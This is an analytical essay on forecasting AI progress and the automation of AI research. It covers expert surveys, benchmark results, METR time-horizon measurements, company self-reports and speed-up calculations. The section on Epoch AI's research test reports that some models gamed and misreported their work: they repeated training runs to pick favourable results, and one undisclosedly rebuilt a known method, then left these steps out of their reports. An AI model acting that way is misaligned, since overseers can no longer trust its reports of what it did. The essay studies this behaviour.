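The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 32 tasks that the 2022 and 2023 surveys shared came forward by only one year on average. Researchers in 2023 also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those in 2016 had, but they expected 15 of the 18 tasks covered by both surveys to come later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite pattern in a 2019 survey. Its respondents expected many milestones sooner than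 the 2016 group had, but those who had also taken part in 2016 now expected high-level machine intelligence in 2076 instead of 2062. If researchers thought of the milestones as steps towards high-level machine intelligence, we would expect the dates to move together.

The wording of the questions also had a large effect. In 2023, respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. The gap of about 70 years between the forecasts for AI doing every task and AI doing every job is even stranger, and Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it.

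AI researcher was one of the jobs, so the same effect may have made its predicted date later. In 2023 it was still second to last of everything the respondents dated, after surgeon and solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and before only the automation of all jobs. But its date had moved earlier since 2016, while the dates for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon had moved later. The respondents also expected AI to be able to write a machine-learning paper well before it could do the job of an AI researcher. That may be reasonable, since the job involves more than one paper, but it means that the predicted date for automated AI research depends heavily on what the question describes.

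### What happened to the predicted order

The 2023 respondents thought that 33 of the 39 tasks were more likely than not to be feasible within ten years. The six exceptions were discovering the equations that govern a virtual world, replicating a machine-learning paper, writing one, wiring a house, proving publishable theorems and solving a long-standing mathematical problem. All but the wiring are intellectual work. The respondents expected AI to do original mathematics only after robots could fold laundry and two-legged robots could beat people in a five-kilometre race, and 20 years after AI could write a bestselling novel.

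AI reached the mathematics within about three years. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture for three or more dimensions, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

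In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Byrnes's example of a problem that had defeated everyone. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a version of the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It also cites formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Both problems carry million-dollar prizes.

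The predicted 20-year gap was therefore wrong, whether or not AI has written a bestselling novel. Even if AI had written one the day after the survey closed, the gap would have been about three years.

The 2016 predictions with the earliest dates have held up better. Language models could translate and write school essays by about the expected dates, and people still drive nearly all trucks, as expected, since automated truck driving was not predicted until 2027. The researchers were reasonably good at predicting what their methods would soon achieve, and much worse at predicting the order of later advances. AI research was among those later advances, and was expected even later than the mathematics. If they put mathematics late because people find it hard, they may have put AI research late for the same reason. This makes the date of 2096 or later hard to trust, but it doesn't give us a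 better one, because AI research also needs experiments, which can't be checked as quickly as a counterexample.

### Go

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observed that programs for the board game Go had been improving by about one amateur rank a year. At that rate, he wrote, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, about two years after the book was published.

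The trend came from Go programs that chose moves by simulating thousands of random games. AlphaGo combined that method with neural networks that judged positions and suggested moves, so it improved much faster than its predecessors. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano thinks too few people had been working on Go to make the intermediate advances, and he expects fewer such jumps as more money goes into AI.

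Yudkowsky has used AlphaGo as evidence against forecasters who expect smooth progress. He recalled in 2021 that superforecasters had given it a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol and that he had not disagreed with them. A reader checked the records and found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, AlphaGo's chance was 65% on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks. Forecasters on these sites had therefore correctly favored AlphaGo, whereas a 20% forecast would have been a bad miss.

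However, they made those forecasts after DeepMind announced the victory over Fan Hui in January, and it was this announcement that surprised people. Having seen a slightly weaker version, forecasters did fairly well about a month ahead, whereas Bostrom's extrapolation, made without one, was off by eight years. This fits Christiano's view that a weaker version gives warning, but the warning was short, since the two matches were only five months apart and the public learned of the first less than two months before the second.

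In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that in 2014 he had not foreseen that computers would beat top Go players within two years, and that he couldn't recall anyone who had. He thought it very hard to tell how much thinking a task requires, even when the rules are as clear as those of Go. He also treated some milestones as much more informative than others. In January 2016 he wrote that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained, because its networks could play well without looking ahead, and that the computer victory at chess and robotic cars had not been such signs.

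### Companions, output and self-driving cars

Ngo also asked what would be the most impressive technology that companies sold before AI killed everyone. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, because nobody needs a regulator's approval to release one. He expected economic output to stay on its earlier trend. He also said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. That November, he called that last prediction incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that".

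The answer about companions was right. Chatbots now hold fluent conversations in character, and in July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an animated anime companion to its Grok app. The answer about output has also held so far, since the world economy kept growing by roughly 3% a year through 2025. But this is still weak evidence, because steady growth this early is also consistent with the gradual view.

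His first answer about cars was wrong. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had been selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020, and by 2025 it was providing more than 200,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Astral Codex Ten gives a stricter version, that the world might end before ordinary people can buy a driverless car, and this was still open in 2025. The softened version can hardly be wrong, because something that wouldn't surprise him may still never happen.

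Yudkowsky's doubts were about regulators, not technology. He told Ngo that people able to build human-level AI could build a self-driving car if they wanted to. A forecaster who uses commercial self-driving cars as a milestone is therefore partly measuring how fast regulators work. AI Impacts avoided this problem by asking when a task would be feasible, whether or not anyone chose to do it.

### The mathematics olympiad

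After months of looking for a question they disagreed on, Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on whether AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, a disagreement that Astral Codex Ten describes as small.

Grace and colleagues point out that in April 2024 the AI Index, an annual report on the field, still listed competition-level mathematics among the areas where AI trailed people. Three months later, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point below gold. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold.

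Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability that Christiano had. On this question alone, someone who had trusted their judgement equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. But both men thought gold unlikely. The result is also little evidence for a sudden takeoff, because AI went from just below gold to gold in a year. Fairly smooth progress can still reach a milestone well before a believer in smooth progress expects.

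### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Their median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on benchmarks (standard tests) related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow and overestimated public attention to AI.

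Half of these forecasters expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. Their accuracy over one year is weak evidence for that date, since they could have been right about test scores and wrong about what the scores lead to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 from a panel of experts. The panel was forecasting a somewhat different event, when most of its members would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. Even so, the 20-year difference is far larger than any error a year of benchmark results could reveal.

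### Questions that people find easy

In the month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Kelly and colleagues at Google published a test of 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one AI model in a trial group had got wrong. Each question belongs to a family of four, an original and three variants that change names, layout or other details but need the same skill. Four people tried each original without tools, and the researchers discarded it if more than one failed. People took a median of about a minute on the visual and spatial originals that remained.

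Eighteen models then answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues scored them in two main ways. The first is ordinary accuracy on a single try. The second is the chance of being right every time when a model answers each of the four questions in a family four times, which makes sixteen answers in all. If c of the six recorded answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is:

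C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. One wrong answer out of six gives a question a score of 5/15, or one third, although single-try accuracy on that question is 83%. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
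| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

These failures tend to cluster on particular questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on each answer, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were very few errors on the other three questions.

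Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. With more reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's sixteen-answer score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

People and models also did worst on different questions. People were most accurate on visual questions, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical ones, at 76%. The models averaged 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical ones. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Of these types, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

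This is the pattern Moravec described, but the choice of questions may have exaggerated it. The researchers looked for questions that seemed easy for people and that at least one model had answered wrongly, so the correlation might be weaker for ordinary questions. The human figures also come from a larger set of original questions than the model figures, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

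The test also did not find people more reliable than the best models. People were right 91% of the time on the originals that survived the selection, less often than GPT-6.2 Astra was on the full test. Nobody asked them to answer all four versions four times. Some of their mistakes were slips, such as missing one when listing the capital letters in a sentence. For a forecaster, the more important result is that the models' remaining failures were in places where few people would have looked for them.

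### What is left of the ladder

AI has not mastered tasks in the order people find them easy. AI systems achieved gold-medal-level scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad before they could reliably count the objects in a photo. Someone who expected AI to master easy tasks first would have taken the miscounts as a sign that the Olympiad result was far away. AI's current skills may therefore be a poor guide to how close it is to self-improvement.

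The same mistake is possible with recursive self-improvement, because many simple skills are not prerequisites for it. An AI can write training code without being able to count mugs in a picture. It might need better vision to read a graph or repair equipment in a data centre, but a laboratory could give it the graph's numbers as text and have people do the repairs.

Success on a hard task does not show that AI has mastered everything that looks easier. In mathematics, one correct attempt is enough, because a proof checker can find the one correct proof among a thousand that a model produces. Tao's remark about the Jacobian counterexample describes an ideal case, in which the answer is very hard to find and very easy to check.

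Errors do more damage in a long research project, because later steps build on earlier ones. If a project has 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 98% of the time, it will get all 100 right only 13% of the time. If checks catch and correct nine out of ten errors, the figure rises to 82%. The mathematical results are therefore better evidence about AI's ability to find new algorithms, which a computer can test quickly, than about its ability to run a months-long research programme, where mistakes may stay hidden until a large training run fails.

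Self-improvement requires several abilities, and a forecaster would do better to track each one separately, because the last to arrive may not be the one that people find hardest.

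## Measuring how much AI research AI can do

The AI abilities most likely to predict recursive self-improvement are those that developers use to build the next model, such as writing training code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Improvements in these abilities can speed up AI research, unlike improvements in playing Go or folding laundry. Researchers have measured them using short tests that a computer can mark, records of work inside AI companies, and whole projects judged by experts. AI does much better on the short tests than on the projects.

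### Tests that a computer can mark

METR built RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems, such as making code run faster. At launch, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when each had two hours per problem. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with a total of 32. The agents made quick gains and then stalled, so someone who saw only the two-hour result would have thought AI had already overtaken researchers.

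MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set of data. *AI R&D Automation* reports success rates of 16.9% for OpenAI's o1 at launch and 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3 in February 2026. On CORE-Bench, where an agent gets the code and data behind a published study and must reproduce the results, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

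PaperBench is harder than CORE-Bench because the agent has to replicate a machine-learning paper without the original code. When OpenAI released it in 2025, the best model scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, researchers with doctoral training scored 41% after 48 hours, while the best model scored 27%. These scores are too old to describe today's models, but the gap between CORE-Bench and PaperBench shows how much easier the work is when the code is provided.

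All these tests have a fixed goal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that raising a score step by step can't lead an agent to a good hypothesis or teach it when to abandon an approach and start again. A test by the company Prime Intellect shows how a fixed goal helps agents. They had to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few steps as possible, starting from a method that needed 3,290 steps. People had already reduced that to about 2,600. The agents had to find the improvements themselves, but they knew that a better method existed and which number to reduce, and researchers working on a new problem often know neither.

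Burtsev adds that such benchmarks measure parts of the feedback loop but not how much a better score speeds up the development of the next model. That depends on what fraction of the potential gain survives review, testing and training. He calls this fraction operational closure. A team of people and AI can have higher closure than an agent that works alone, if most of the agent's results fail their checks.

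### Time horizons

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR converts success into a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. People with the right skills first do the tasks against the clock. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One simple way to write such a curve is:

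P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With H = 8 hours and k = 1, the agent succeeds on half of eight-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 99% of five-minute tasks. A company therefore can't hand a day's work to an agent with a horizon of one working day and rely on the result. The horizon measures how long the task would take a person, and the agent may finish it in minutes.

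*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the method, combined RE-Bench with a larger set of software tasks and 66 short ones. It gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Starting from o3's horizon at its release in April 2025, 19 months of growth would give a horizon of 12 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 49 hours with a four-month one.

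Both figures are beyond the range that METR first measured. In its February progress report, METR (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once an AI succeeds at nearly every task in a set, its horizon depends on the few longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) also found, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, that the result depended heavily on how its staff chose to process the model's attempts.

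The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially. However, METR had to estimate how long the longer tasks would take people. If its estimates are twice the true times, the measured horizon could be up to twice its true length, an error equal to four months of progress at the faster rate.

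METR also tested judgement in the same update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own staff's job, and its researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on code and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, but nobody can check a choice of research direction so quickly. A rising time horizon on software tasks may therefore be weak evidence of when AI will be able to choose what to study.

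### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial can measure whether AI helps people with their ordinary work. In METR's best-known trial, from early 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had reduced their time by 20%.

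The slowdown is weak evidence about current AI, because the models of early 2025 were much weaker and some of the developers had little practice with them. The developers' misjudgment still matters, because much of the recent evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them. The developers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they had worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's engineers were wrong by the same factor when they estimated a fourfold gain, but if they were, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold.

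METR researcher Kwa (2026) explains that METR could not run a comparable trial again because developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly. Such a trial requires developers to do some of their tasks without AI. If they withhold the tasks where they most want AI's help, the trial covers only the rest and underestimates AI's effect. The method therefore became less useful as the effect grew large enough to matter for forecasts.

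### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies can directly observe how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, up from a few per cent in January 2025. On a test of making code run faster, the speedup Claude achieved rose from threefold to 52-fold in under a year, according to Gaugr.

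A later figure comes closer to measuring research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did by itself, with only high-level supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is a very fast rise, but people were still closely involved in about three quarters of the work in August, three months after AI's share of the code had passed 80%.

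Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. As recently as June 2026, agents had contributed less effort than people. This count doesn't measure the value of the results. If a researcher runs four agents on the same problem and discards three of the answers, the work of all four is still counted.

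OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved the company's researchers several weeks by helping to post-train a smaller model, Luna. (Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.) Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), does not mention this. It says that none of the models reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both statements can be true, because adapting a finished model by known methods is a small part of creating a new one.

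Each company chooses which of its figures to publish. Anthropic released its June figures while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for an industry-wide pause. Investors and people who want a pause might both like evidence of fast progress, so the release doesn't show which way any bias would run.

### Why AI can write most of the code without speeding up research as much

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before. A project that used to take 1 unit of time now takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 units, so research goes

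1/(0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster.

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people, the other 20% takes up 71% of the remaining time, so further gains have to come mostly from speeding up that part. Doubling its speed would make research 5.6 times as fast overall, while having AI do its own part a hundred times as fast as people would bring the overall speedup to only 4.8. Even if AI did its part instantly, research would go only five times as fast.

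Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of code that AI writes, whereas the calculation used 80% of the work. If coding is half of a researcher's job and AI writes 80% of the code ten times faster, AI has sped up only 40% of the job, and the gain is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or 1.6. Time spent checking AI's work reduces the gain further. In the original example, if people spend a quarter as long checking AI's part as they would have spent doing it, this adds 0.2 units of time, and the gain falls from 3.6 to 2.1.

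These calculations assume that researchers do the same projects as before, only faster. Kwa shows that this can't be what happened at Anthropic. If coding were half the job and became eight times faster while nothing else changed, projects would go 1.8 times faster and the company would produce 1.8 times as much code. It produced eight times as much, so researchers must be using much more code per project, for example by running analyses they would once have skipped.

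Kwa uses a standard formula from economics that allows for such a change. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, then the increase in output per researcher is:

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. Kwa also varied how easily extra code can replace other kinds of work, and U changed little. If code is a poor replacement, AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce that much code, which leaves researchers far more time for other work, and U is 2.75. If code is a very good replacement, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, but only about four times as fast, and U is 3.07.

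The formula can still overestimate the gain if a line of code is worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83 and, after allowing for AI being less helpful with important code, gets a gain of only 1.8 to 2.1. People also write code because it has become easy. For example, Kwa's colleagues have diagrammed every dependency within a project and redone a project's entire statistics for a single check. Kwa's final estimate of the gain from coding agents alone is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

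More productive researchers still have to share a limited supply of chips. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power fixed, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and Kwa's preferred estimate of 2.5 makes it 1.7 times as fast. Researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the speed. An eightfold rise in code could therefore be real without doubling the pace of research.

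### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Doubling matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold. In April 2026 the company said AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. In August it said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the August document. Its central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

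METR then made its own estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They fitted trends to Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues also used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

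| Date in 2026 | Source | What it estimates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Speed-up of all AI progress at the company due to AI | "Well short of" 2 |
| July | Kwa | Output per researcher, from coding agents alone | About 2.5 |
| July | Kwa, using Greenblatt's formula | Speed-up of AI progress after allowing for limited chips | About 1.7 to 1.8 |
| August | Anthropic | Speed-up of research due to AI | "Not yet" 2 |
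| November | METR | Speed-up of models' improvement from all causes | 1.9 |

The last figure includes the effects of causes other than AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training computation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, which is close to the estimate from Greenblatt's formula. The agreement is encouraging because one figure comes from counting code and the other from testing models, but both are rough enough that it could be a coincidence.

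The 1.9 figure also depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the index might not reflect slower progress in judgement.

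Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, internal results from unreleased models rule out a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but someone who saw only public models could still argue for one.

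METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. If a company's own staff and its outside reviewers can't clearly tell whether its models have crossed a threshold, that threshold is a poor milestone, even if the ability it is meant to track is important.

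### Giving AI a whole research question

A more direct test is to give AI a research problem that people have solved and see whether it can solve it too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper that introduced the method, had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and no internet access.

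Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain when Epoch AI compared the two after similar amounts of time. A more generous reading puts the figure at 35%, but that doesn't account for how much Sol's method slowed training. Sol seems to have copied its improvement from earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good ones. If a useless method's score varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet it mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol did not mention them in its own. A laboratory using such agents would have to check every result,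 as in the example where checking reduced a 3.6-fold gain to 2.1-fold.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, so their results show something about how well they carry out a known idea, not whether they can invent one. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original method, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

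The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, and most ideas that human researchers try do not. Nobody gave a human team the same 3,000 hours to see whether it would have found something as good. The test also covers only one invention. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

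Kirgis and colleagues used a broader question and human judges. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional credit for computing. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's papers. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

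The agent started well, with research directions much like those the authors had chosen. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets, took the weak results as proof that the ideas were wrong, and dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours. It asked other AI systems to review its drafts dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It finished with hours left and more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

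An agent that gave up with time and money left might have had poor instructions or a poor scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. Their method has other weaknesses. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. Models newer than Opus 4.8 were also already available when the results came out.

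Anonymous peer review would avoid the first problem but create others. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. In 2025, an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote a paper good enough for a conference workshop, but it was one of three that its developers submitted.

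Epoch AI has also tested AI on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which tested those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmarks.

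In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in an AI that had to choose between research results without supervision. However, Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI predicted better than experts which research ideas would succeed, and one in which it found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research. But choosing among existing ideas is easier than noticing partway through a project that the approach has failed.

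These tests help explain how AI can speed up research at Anthropic but fail at research when left alone. People at the company choose the problems and discard the bad results, and agents do the engineering in between. This could make progress a good deal faster without AI ever running a project. The failures are therefore evidence that AI has not yet automated all AI research, but we can infer much less from them about how strongly AI is already accelerating it.

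### Perplexity as a single yardstick

A single number for a model's capability would make it easier for laboratories to agree on limits for AI and for forecasters to compare models. One candidate is perplexity, which developers already calculate when they train language models.

Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives every possible next word a probability. If the words that actually follow had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

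perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

For a passage of two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction. (In practice, models predict pieces of words, and two models must read the same text, divided in the same way, for the numbers to be comparable.)

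Perplexity is useful for tracking progress because measuring it doesn't require human experts to time tasks or mark papers. It also changes smoothly as developers train larger models, so it avoids the problem of tests where every new model gets nearly full marks.

However, perplexity does not capture much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, can make the model much better at solving problems without improving its ability to predict text. If laboratories agreed on a limit for perplexity, a laboratory could comply and still make its models far more capable with more reinforcement learning.

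A forecaster who followed only perplexity could also miss much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, because it came from reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown what perplexity a model would need to run a research project. As with the Victorian scientist's record of ship lengths, forecasters couldn't use even a smooth trend to predict when models will reach that point.

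## Turning milestones into a forecast date

A forecaster can turn a smooth trend into a date only after deciding what level AI must reach. Some published forecasts extend a trend to a chosen level, some start from a benchmark and add time for whatever it leaves out, and some simulate AI research speeding itself up. Each approach depends on at least one number that nobody has measured.

### Extending a trend to a required level

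Suppose an AI has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, so it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. If H is the present horizon, R the horizon needed to automate AI research and D the doubling time, then:

time to wait = D × log₂(R/H)

If the required horizon is one working month, R/H is 167/16, or about 10.4, which is 3.4 doublings.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
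|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

Counting from December 2026, the date could be anywhere from February 2028 to January 2031. Requiring a year instead of a month adds 14 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one. Switching from the faster pace to the slower one adds 10 months if the requirement is a month and 21 if it is a year. The required level matters at least as much as the trend. Forecasters have years of data on the trend but none on the required level, because no company has yet automated its research.

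The pace may not stay constant either. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, seven doublings would take 21 months, instead of 28 at a constant pace, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, seven would take 38 months.

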